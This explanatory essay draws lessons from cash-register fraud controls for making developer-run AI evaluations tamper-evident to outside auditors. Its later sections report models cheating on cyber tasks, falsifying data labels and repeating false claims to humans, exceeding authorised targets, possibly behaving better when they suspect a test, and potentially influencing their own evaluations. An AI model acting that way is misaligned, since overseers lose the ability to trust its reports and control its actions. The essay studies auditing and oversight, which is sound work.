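# Making Automated AI Evaluations Tamper-Evident for Outside Auditors: Lessons from Cash-Register Fraud Controls

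## How tills were used to hide sales, and why developer-run AI evaluations pose a similar problem

Electronic sales suppression is a tax fraud in which a business deletes or reduces the sales recorded in its till so that it reports less income and pays less tax. Germany's federal audit office warned of losses from it in 2003. Tax authorities in Europe and Quebec have since responded with certified recording devices, signed records, approval of till software and inspections. An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. AI developers run many of these tests on their own models and their own computers, and regulators and outside auditors must then decide how far to trust the results. The fiscal controls are relevant because they aim to make records tamper-evident, which means that an outsider can detect a change even if nothing prevented it.

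### What a till records

James Ritty, a saloon owner, invented the cash register in 1879 to stop his staff from stealing the takings, and an early advertisement called it the "Incorruptible Cashier". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tells this story in *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2013), a report for which it brought together tax investigators and auditors from thirteen countries. Tax auditors need the same machine to record the owner's sales accurately, which is harder to ensure because the owner buys, programs and keeps it.

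A modern till leaves three records of a day's trade. The first is the receipt, which goes to the customer. The Swedish Tax Agency's advice to businesses, *This is how to use the cash register*, requires one for every sale, even if the customer does not want it, because it assures the customer that the purchase has been recorded in the till. The second is the transaction journal, which is kept inside the machine and lists every sale, void, refund and training entry in order. The third is the end-of-day report, usually called a Z report, which the shopkeeper prints and whose totals go into the accounts and then the tax return. HMRC, the British tax authority, expects Z reports to carry consecutive numbers, a date and a time, and treats the journal as vital support for the totals, according to *CH15600*, a page of its internal manual.

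An auditor who doubts a total can therefore check it by adding up the sales in the journal. This works only if the journal is both unaltered and complete. An unaltered journal can still be missing a sale that nobody entered.

### How owners hid their sales

The oldest way to hide sales needs no software. The owner takes cash without ringing up the sale, or sends some customers to a second till that stays off the books. One Australian restaurant closed its registers at a certain point in the evening, which led to assessments of AUD 8.4 million in tax and penalties. Skimming this way is awkward, though. Some owners kept a second set of books, partly because a future buyer of the business would want to see the real sales.

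Ordinary till functions could hide sales more neatly. A dealer could program many tills to leave refunds and voids out of the journal, keep chosen items off the report, or reset the running grand total to zero. Training mode, which lets a new clerk practise without affecting the day's figures, could stay switched on for one clerk or the whole till while real customers paid. The programming manual described these options, but according to the OECD, suppliers generally gave it only to official dealers.

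Phantomware is hidden inside the till's own software. The owner opens it with an invisible button on the screen, a swipe card or a combination of keys. A menu then lets the owner delete the day's sales one by one or up to a chosen amount. Some versions also adjust the stock records to match and print a private list of the deleted sales, so the owner can track the true figures.

Deleting a sale leaves a gap in the receipt numbers, which an auditor might notice. One program found in Swedish restaurants avoided the gap by replacing expensive dishes with cheaper ones without changing the number of sales. Other programs deleted sales and renumbered the rest. Unbroken receipt numbers are therefore no evidence that the record is complete, at least where the owner's software can rewrite the numbers.

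A zapper alters sales records in much the same way, but from outside the till. The owner plugs in a USB stick or connects over the internet, changes the records and disconnects, so an inspector who examines the till later may find no suspicious program on it. Canadian and American investigators found that some suppliers included the tool free with the till, while others charged up to about CAD 1,500 for a zapper. By 2017, when the OECD published *Technology Tools to Tackle Tax Evasion and Tax Fraud*, foreign providers were selling "sales suppression as a service", in which they altered a shop's data remotely or crashed its hard drive.

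A tax authority that pursued only shopkeepers would have left the suppliers of the fraud tools in business. The OECD concluded that in most cases the retailer who supplied the till had programmed it to allow the fraud, and some suppliers trained the customer as well. Suppliers also learned from investigations. After Nordic tax authorities uncovered one phantomware program, its manufacturer obtained information about their findings, and investigators later found a version that removed most traces of the original sales and changed the time stamps on the data files.

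Some businesses still use tills to hide sales. The United Kingdom has no mandatory till standards, and HMRC's *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2026), a consultation on them, describes a case in which owners deleted sales through a mobile phone app. The app left no trace of the deletions in the database, but investigators became suspicious because the transaction sequence had gaps that the businesses could not explain. They pursued fourteen cases and recovered £1.3 million in tax. In another case, a supplier admitted setting up tills to help customers evade tax and teaching them how to do it.

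### The scale of the losses

Revenu Québec, the province's tax agency, estimated that it lost CAD 417 million to these techniques in 2007-2008. In 2008, the Canada Revenue Agency charged the owners of four restaurants with zapping nearly 200,000 cash transactions worth CAD 4.6 million. The average transaction was about CAD 23, roughly an ordinary restaurant bill, which suggests how routine the deletions had become. The CAD 417 million and CAD 4.6 million figures come from the OECD's 2013 report, which carries a notice of a corrigendum on the page where they appear.

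In about 2,000 audits between 2006 and 2010, Swedish auditors found that restaurants, hairdressers, clothes shops, food stores and other businesses had under-reported 20-40% of their turnover. The unpaid tax came to about EUR 150 million, or EUR 75,000 per audit. The 20-40% range covers only the audited businesses and does not separate sales deleted by zappers from cash that never reached a till, so it does not measure the share of all Swedish cash sales that software erased. Slovenian inspections give some evidence of how sales were hidden. When inspectors visited shops at the end of the trading day, they found three times the volume of sales in the systems that they found on other days.

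All of these numbers are based on detected cases or on extrapolation from them. HMRC acknowledges that the scale of the fraud is difficult to calculate because it is hidden, although its investigations suggest that the fraud is still growing.

### From a test task to a published score

An evaluation pipeline is the software that runs an AI evaluation. It sends tasks to a model, collects and grades the answers, and reports a score. *Inspect*, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, divides this work into three components.

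The example tests whether a model can keep track of what other people believe. Its dataset is a table of questions and target answers. In one question, the boots start in the bathtub, Jackson leaves the room, Chloe moves the boots to the pantry, and the model must say where the boots were at the beginning. The target is "bathtub". A "solver" puts the question to the model, which in this example reasons step by step, answers, and then criticises its own answer. A "scorer" then compares the result with the target, using an AI model to mark the answers because they tend to be wordy. It combines the marks into a single figure for the whole dataset.

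The harness is the part of the pipeline that presents the tasks, gives the model its tools and stores the transcripts. It has little to do for a question about boots, but when the task is to break into a simulated computer network, it must supply a sealed-off computer, let the model issue commands and decide when to stop. A run is one execution of the whole procedure on one model with one set of settings. By default, Inspect writes the log of each run to a folder called "logs" inside the working directory of whoever started it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation.

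A developer may make many test runs while preparing a release, and then chooses what to publish in a blog post or in a system card, the document that describes a new model and its risks. Readers often get little more than the score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and looked for the settings needed to repeat each test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark (a standard set of tasks) and metric. They also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers had reported none of the basic settings, and the outsiders had reported 16.6% of them on average.

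In the first week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) observed that a reader going by the published scores alone might have ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 above OpenAI's GPT-6 for coding, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubted this ranking because companies often publish such scores with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools that produced them.

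Many people still act on these numbers. Companies use coding scores to decide which tools to buy (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*), and developers use them to promote new models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds policymakers, investors and insurers, who need to know whether the safeguards a developer has promised exist. Developers also rely on evaluations to decide whether a model is too risky to release.

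### Who holds the record

That last use creates the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe developers that compete on capability and speed while also judging when their own systems are too dangerous to sell, and they warn of pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. A shopkeeper faces a simpler temptation, but the arrangement is the same. The party that would gain from a skewed result keeps the only full record, and everyone else sees a summary prepared by that party, whether it is the shop's tax return or the developer's published score.

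A summary of sales or AI test results can look sound even when it is misleading. HMRC's *Electronic sales suppression* (2026), a factsheet on the penalties for possessing suppression tools, describes altered till records that "appear to be correct and complete". According to Brundage and colleagues, public information about AI models rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether the developer softened or withheld a bad finding. Outside assessors could not easily supply this information because, as of December 2025, most had only the access of an ordinary user, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that drew on non-public information.

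Even till functions with a legitimate purpose, such as training mode, have counterparts in AI evaluation software. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* page lists a command that excludes chosen samples of a finished log from its metrics, and another that scores chosen samples as empty attempts. Both can be useful, for instance when a test environment breaks halfway through a task. The commands are publicly documented, whereas the till manuals went to dealers, but a reader cannot tell from the final score alone whether anyone used either command.

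The complaints against AI developers are milder than those against the four Canadian restaurants. *GardenBench* (2026), a proposal for a daily test of language models, describes evaluation as largely a closed-door practice in which providers publish the results that suit them, and notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores on certain benchmarks than the models' creators did. Publishing selectively is much less serious than deleting a log. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported on the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. These gaps don't prove bad faith, because different settings can produce them.

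In the same data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, but that party was often someone other than the developer. Results reported only by the developer made up 15.1% of those for agent benchmarks (which test models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) and 0.8% of those for safety benchmarks. Self-reporting is therefore mostly a concern for what never becomes public: tests on unreleased models, internal runs, and the evidence behind release decisions.

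### Where the comparison strains

A customer leaves a shop with a receipt, and perhaps a card statement as well, and has no particular reason to help the shop cheat. An auditor can also compare the shop's purchases with its recorded sales, such as deliveries of wine with glasses sold. An evaluation has no such second party. The developer's harness sends the questions to the developer's model, and no outsider has a copy of the answers. But an outsider with access to the same model and settings can run a test again, which a tax inspector cannot do with a past sale.

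Tax authorities oversee far more businesses than an AI authority would. HMRC counts about 547,000 retail and wholesale businesses in the United Kingdom and considers it impractical to investigate them one at a time. Few companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones; Brundage and colleagues give seven as examples when they compare company safety policies. An authority could get to know each of them well, but it would have few companies to compare, whereas tax auditors spot suspicious restaurants partly by comparing their margins with those of hundreds of others. It also couldn't count on having a separate supplier to regulate, because an AI developer employs the engineers who could alter its own harness, while a restaurant owner usually needs somebody else to write a zapper.

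An evaluation score is also harder to interpret than the price of a lunch, because it depends on the prompt, the tools, how the harness samples answers and how much computing power the model may use. For this reason, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a review of developers' reports on chemical and biological risks, treats evaluations as a "lower bound" on what a model could do. The test itself may also be faulty, and preserving its log perfectly would not correct it. OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, which Ganhotra presents as the most visible case of wider problems with wrong reference answers and with test material that had leaked into training data.

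Shopkeepers also cheat in one direction, by hiding sales. The OECD found no evidence of businesses using these techniques to inflate their sales, though it thought money launderers might. A developer can have reasons to raise a score on a coding benchmark that helps sell the product, and to lower one on a test of whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such weapons tests, warns about developers that report only results with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if users found a way around them. An auditor therefore has to know whether the developer would benefit from a higher or a lower score on each test. Unlike the sales a till records, the model being tested may itself cheat. All five models that the UK AI Security Institute examined for cheating on cyber tasks did so, according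 to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### Hashes, signatures and chains

The fiscal controls and the proposals for AI both use three cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and in practice any change to the data gives a different one. Someone who has kept only the fingerprint can therefore check later whether a long file has changed.

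A hash chain links records by using each record's fingerprint to calculate the next one. Suppose a café makes three sales and uses a toy rule: multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the price, and keep the last two digits. The first calculation starts from zero. The last column shows what happens if the owner later changes the lunch price from 12 to 2.

| Sale | Price | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
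|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lunch | 12 | 33 | 23 |
| Cake | 5 | 36 | 66 |

The owner changed only the lunch entry, but that also changed the cake's fingerprint and would change the fingerprint of every later sale. An inspector who had noted the number 36 would see that something earlier was different. The toy rule is easy to beat, since raising the cake entry to 75 brings the last fingerprint back to 36. With real hash functions, finding such a substitute is practically impossible.

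The chain still does not help if the inspector noted nothing, because the owner can recalculate every fingerprint and present a consistent new chain. A digital signature, which is a code made with a secret key, addresses this. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the data and whether the data have changed since. If a device signs the 36 with a secret key the owner cannot reach, the owner can work out the 66 but cannot sign it. HMRC describes tills that both sign each receipt and link it to the one before.

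If the owner never rings up a sale, it gets no fingerprint and its absence breaks no link in the chain. The café could sell a second cake for cash without ringing it up, and the chain of three would still pass every check.

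## Listing the ways an evaluation record can mislead

Since no single safeguard covers every kind of false record, an authority should first list the points where a false or partial figure could enter, then look for a safeguard that would reveal it at each point. Tax officials already have such a list for cash registers.

### Five risk areas

The list began in the Netherlands, where till suppliers and the tax authority were developing a quality mark for reliable tills. The OECD's expert group adapted it into a general model with five risk areas, which follow the stages of a sale through the machine.

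The first area, integrity of the transaction, requires staff to enter each sale completely, correctly and on time. The software must store every action on the till and leave a clear audit trail. Internal memory holds the transaction data behind every report, and the OECD sees the greatest risk here because suppression software operates there. External files are copies that leave the till, for instance when the journal is full or when the day's sales go to the back-office computer. They include backups, which an owner can tamper with but which may also preserve sales the owner deleted elsewhere. Reporting covers the totals that go into the accounts and the tax return.

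An evaluation result takes a similar route from test task to published score. The OECD wrote only about cash registers, so the last two columns below extend its model.

| Risk area | In a till | In an evaluation pipeline | What an auditor might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the transaction | A sale that nobody rings up, or that a clerk enters in training mode | An unlogged run; a run labelled "development"; answers from a different model variant | More computing time than the logged runs explain; a "development" run with the full task set and final settings; a model identifier that does not match the released model |
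| Software | A till programmed to keep refunds out of the journal | A changed grader, prompt or time limit | Identical answers with different marks in two runs |
| Internal memory | Deleted or substituted sales | Edited transcripts, or samples missing from a finished log | Fewer samples than the dataset contains; an answer that does not follow from the steps before it |
| External files | Altered backups or transfers to the accounts | Altered or incomplete copies of logs in shared storage or an auditor's folder | A backup containing runs that the main folder lacks |
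| Reporting | A daily report that omits chosen items | A selective report that gives only the best variant or the welcome results | A published score that matches one run out of several; a planned test with no result |

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Engineers need development runs to check whether the harness works, just as new clerks need training mode. A "development" label becomes suspicious if somebody attached it after seeing the score, so the OECD's "on time" criterion matters as much as its "complete" and "correct" criteria.

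### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-documented AI case falls under reporting and comes from Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes are used to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had privately tested several versions of a model before publishing the score of the one they preferred.

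Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks, bringing its total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

Publishing only the best of several scores tends to overstate a model's ability, because every score is partly luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

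LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the site's policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It also points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. They did, but that doesn't answer the complaint, since a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

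LMArena's better argument is that new votes keep arriving after the release and shrink the advantage. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero after that. Singh and colleagues obtained larger gains in simulations, but their figures are hard to reconcile, with about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

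The size of the advantage therefore remains in dispute. LMArena did not include the count of 27 variants in its list of errors. It promised that if a model's developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The label would warn readers that the variant had been selected from a larger group, but it would not show how the others had scored.

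### Testing one model and releasing another

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena that came from "an experimental chat version", not the version the public could download. Willison reproduces the announcement in *Llama 4*.

After testers noticed, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model tuned to human preferences. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the tuned model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena added the ordinary version, it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

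Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Despite its headline, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that no rule specifically forbade customised entries. Meta's announcement also included the word "experimental".

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation*. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* notes that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed differences between cloud services for outsiders' failure to reproduce the scores. Those differences could explain some of the gaps, but not why a customised model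 was on the leaderboard.

A hash chain over LMArena's votes would have shown no tampering, because the votes were genuine. An auditor would have needed proof of which model received them.

The tested and released versions can also differ when nobody is trying to raise a score. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round them, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The institute's record of its test was still accurate, but it described a configuration that OpenAI said it had since changed.

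### Fraud, error and choice of method

The five areas show where a problem is in the pipeline, but not why it is there. An auditor who treats every discrepancy as fraud will soon lose the cooperation of honest engineers.

Some recent corrections seem to have fixed simple mistakes. OpenAI replaced the scores for HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the original runs. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after two days because several figures had the wrong model name and the text gave the wrong effort level (a setting for how much work the model puts into a task) for one result. Both companies dated and described their corrections, so readers can see what changed.

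Errors in the test itself are harder to see from a log. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found the official answer wrong in 63 of the 69 disputed questions they examined, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. This would expose faulty tests but not runs that a developer kept private.

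Other differences arise because competent people make different choices. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a score of 80.8% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which rose to 81.4% when the prompt told the model to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times. The choice of harness made a larger difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the model scored 57.5% in one harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own, and a developer could honestly report either figure if it named the harness.

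Picking the highest score would make a product look better than it is on a leaderboard, but it can be the cautious choice in a test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, which are copies saved at different points in training, and based its assessment of dangerous capabilities on the highest score any snapshot reached.

The same log entry can have several explanations. If a grader changed between two runs, an engineer may have fixed a bug, loaded the wrong version by accident, or looked for a more lenient grader after a bad result. A tamper-evident log can show that the grader changed and when. To judge the reason, an auditor would have to ask whether the change came after someone saw the score, whether the developer also regraded earlier runs, and whether the developer's corrections nearly always moved results in its favour.

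Most current audits cannot prove intent. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level. At the lower two, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them.

### AI models that work on their own evaluations

Cash-register controls assume that a person alters the record. AI developers now also have to consider that the model being evaluated might alter it. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating that same model, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with harmful goals its developers did not intend, could use such work to influence the measurement of its own abilities.

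Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals. The argument is partly circular, since some of the evidence behind it may have come through software that the model had helped to repair, but Anthropic also drew on trial use inside the company and on studies of the model's internal workings. In a separate report, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible".

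Evaluation records can also mislead in a more ordinary way, without a hostile model. Anthropic warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. If an AI agent changes a grader and an engineer approves the change without reading it, the engineer will appear in the log as responsible for a change they can't explain.

Models also grade each other's work. Opus 4.6 served as a grader and transcript reviewer in the assessment of its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online digest of Anthropic's system cards. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, most of the Opus 4.6 system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. OpenAI similarly had GPT-5.4 Thinking read GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning for signs that the model was tailoring its behavior to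 its overseers, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as the monitor in other tests.

These automated judges make mistakes that don't show in the final score. In one OpenAI test, a monitor had to judge whether Astra got the user's consent before acting. When staff read the cases the monitor got wrong, most turned out to be disagreements between the monitor and the grader rather than attempts by Astra to hide its reasoning. Sometimes the user gave approval in a later message that the monitor could not see.

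A model can falsify data that it is supposed to record. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. After some of the falsifications, however, Astra repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction when questioned.

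The problem also occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to Constantin's *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (2026). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories then assessed 135 AI-written research papers and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Their results showed the limits of checking only the final manuscript, and an auditor who receives only a finished evaluation report faces the same limits.

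Automation therefore belongs under several of the five headings. A model that can edit the harness is a software risk, and one that can write to the log folder is a risk to internal memory. For each run, the auditor would want to know which models wrote code, which models graded, and whether the tested model or a closely related model could alter the results.

### Truthful records of unusual behaviour

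In mid-2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. It gave a model very hard hacking tasks and placed a vulnerable but forbidden server nearby as a honeypot, or bait. OpenAI reported on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added an explanation of how the test related to Astra's training, and cautioned that an absence of failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

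Astra may have behaved well because it recognised a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model. In 9.6% of them, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that the task might be an evaluation, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo found such signs in 50.6% of its samples when Astra reasoned at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

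Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, argued that a sudden fall to zero is itself alarming when the model would certainly be caught. The commentator Isaac King objected that critics would have treated any number as bad news. Mowshowitz replied that a fall of 50-75% would have been reassuring, but "almost never" suggests that the model has learned when to behave.

In OpenAI's data, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol among the replayed tasks in which neither model voiced any awareness of a test. But a model may have been aware of a test without saying so, and Astra has more control over what it says than Sol does. When OpenAI told the models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%.

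A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In simulated hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly identified a simulation, the results would be weaker evidence of what it would do in a real environment. The institute added that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

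No transaction journal can settle such questions. A waiter who rings up every drink while an inspector sits at the bar produces an accurate record of that hour, and its signatures and hash chain will pass every check because nobody has changed it. In the same way, a complete and signed log could prove that Astra left the honeypot alone in every run, but not what Astra would do in a run it believed to be real.

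Keeping the full transcripts still helps, since OpenAI could count the signs of test awareness only because it had kept and searched the model's reasoning. If a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down, the transcripts won't show it, and an auditor would need evidence from ordinary use. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour when it works with tools outside the company, but that monitoring relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI says is less revealing in Astra than in earlier models.

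## Making sure every run enters the record

If a developer runs an evaluation ten times and logs only nine of the runs, it can still sign all nine logs correctly. Those logs will pass every check, just as a café's records would if it never rang up one of its sales. An authority therefore has to make sure that every run leaves a record before it can rely on signatures and hash chains.

### What a missing run can hide

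Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves more than 15 of 100 dangerous tasks. Its new model has a true success rate of 20%, so it needs the safeguards. But the score on each run depends partly on chance, and the developer would save time and money if the model scored 15 or below.

If the model has a 20% chance of solving each task, independently of the others, the probability that it solves exactly k tasks is

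C(100, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 100. Adding up the results for every k from 0 to 15 gives 0.1285. A single run therefore falls at or below the threshold about 13% of the time and stays above it about 87% of the time. The chance that ten independent runs all stay above it is 0.8715^10, or about 25%. The other 75% of the time, at least one run gives the developer the score it wants, and the log of that run is genuine.

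If the record held all ten runs, an auditor could treat them as 1,000 attempts. A model with a 20% success rate has less than a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding on 150 or fewer of them.

The 75% figure assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the scores from repeated runs more alike. A model that always solves the same 20 tasks and never solves the other 80 scores 20 every time, so its developer gains nothing by repeating the test. The table gives the chance that at least one run scores 15 or lower, and its last column shows a case between these extremes.

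| Number of runs | Every task has a 20% chance | 40 tasks have a 50% chance, 60 have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 8% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 75% | 55% |
| 20 | 94% | 80% |

The calculation also assumes that the developer changes nothing between runs. A developer that tries a different prompt or a shorter time limit each time may get a low score sooner.

### A bill for every customer

Tax authorities dealt with missing sales by making sure someone else had a record of each sale. Since 1 September 2010, Quebec has required most restaurants to give customers bills and keep copies, as Revenu Québec explained to owners at the time in *Information for Restaurateurs*. A later edition, *Information for restaurateurs*, told owners to hand over the bill without delay and "not just upon request", even if the meal was free. Each bill has its own number and lists every dish with its price. An owner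 who writes "daily special no. 1" on the bill must keep the dated menu so that an inspector can see what the customer ate.

The owner can destroy the restaurant's copy of a bill but not the customer's. Restaurants registered for sales tax must also print their bills through a recording device and send the agency a summary every month. They must send it even if they sold nothing, and the brochure's sample summary shows zero bills and a total of $0.00. Without that rule, a missing summary could mean that the restaurant was closed or that its owner was hiding sales. The penalty for filing late is $25 a day, up to $2,500 for each summary.

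Quebec lets restaurants reprint bills for training and cancel transactions, but a training copy must carry the words "document de formation", and owners must keep the paperwork behind every cancellation for six years after the year of the sale. The OECD's 2017 report suggests that laws could also restrict training mode and the recording of refunds. It lists the till's operating mode among the data a receipt can carry. Printing the mode would show whether the till was in training mode when a real customer paid.

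If a restaurant and a customer have signed an agreement for a wedding, conference or other group event, the owner enters the agreement's reference number, the date, the maximum number of guests and the estimated price into the device before the event. The owner later staples the printout to the request for payment. An inspector could then ask about any event that was entered in the device but has no invoice.

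### Whether customers check

Many governments reward customers for getting receipts, because customers rarely lose anything when a shop fails to report a sale. In *Enlisting Consumers in Tax Enforcement*, Naritomi, Nyamdavaa and Campbell (2025) counted 44 countries that had tried such incentives over the past 40 years. Most used lotteries in which a receipt serves as a ticket.

Portugal's lottery reportedly ran from 2014 to 2023. Customers gave their tax number when they paid, and the invoice entered the draw automatically. For a special draw in December 2023, with three prizes of EUR 50,000 each, the tax authority counted 776.8 million eligible invoices from 11.9 million consumers (Portal das Finanças, 2023). Consumers could also use their invoices to reduce their income tax, which may have attracted them more than the lottery did. *Please give me an invoice*, a study of why Portuguese consumers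 asked for invoices, found that tax benefits had a stronger effect than the lottery.

The best evidence that such schemes work comes from São Paulo, Brazil, which combined tax rebates, a lottery and a website for complaints about shops. *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) found that firms' reported sales rose by at least 21% over four years. Tax revenue, net of the rewards, rose by 9.3%.

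Only 1% of consumers in the scheme filed complaints, but they did so against 20% of firms, according to Naritomi and colleagues. After its first complaint, a firm issued 7% more receipts and reported 3% more revenue. Shopkeepers could not tell which customers would complain, so a few complainers could worry many shops.

Shops can respond by offering customers a discount to go without a receipt, which is easiest with regulars. In Uruguay, tax rebates for electronic payments did not improve compliance, partly because the firms that accepted cards were already more honest. Receipts also achieve little if nobody compares them with tax returns. In Uganda, buyers and sellers reported different values for the same transactions, but the tax authority did not systematically compare the two sets of figures it held. Customers therefore seem to help mainly when they are rewarded, can complain easily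 and expect the authority to act.

### Filing the plan before the run

The nearest AI equivalent of Quebec's wedding entry is preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting any data. Medical researchers have long preregistered clinical trials, and the American register ClinicalTrials.gov, launched in 2000, holds more than half a million entries.

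Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI agents badly need preregistration because they are so easy to rerun. Vaccaro tested whether language models' answers drift towards a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The results ranged from a strong drift towards the number to a strong drift away from it, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their tasks and metrics are fixed. Researchers still have some room to pick a result, since the choice of harness can change the score.

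Under Vaccaro's template, researchers file the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on time and retries, and the rules for handling refusals and unreadable answers. If another model grades the answers, they also file its version and instructions. They must disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand, since someone who tried fifteen may have chosen the one that gave the expected result.

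A safety test also needs an agreed meaning for each possible result. To meet the minimum standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In the example above, the plan would fix the 15% threshold and the number of runs.

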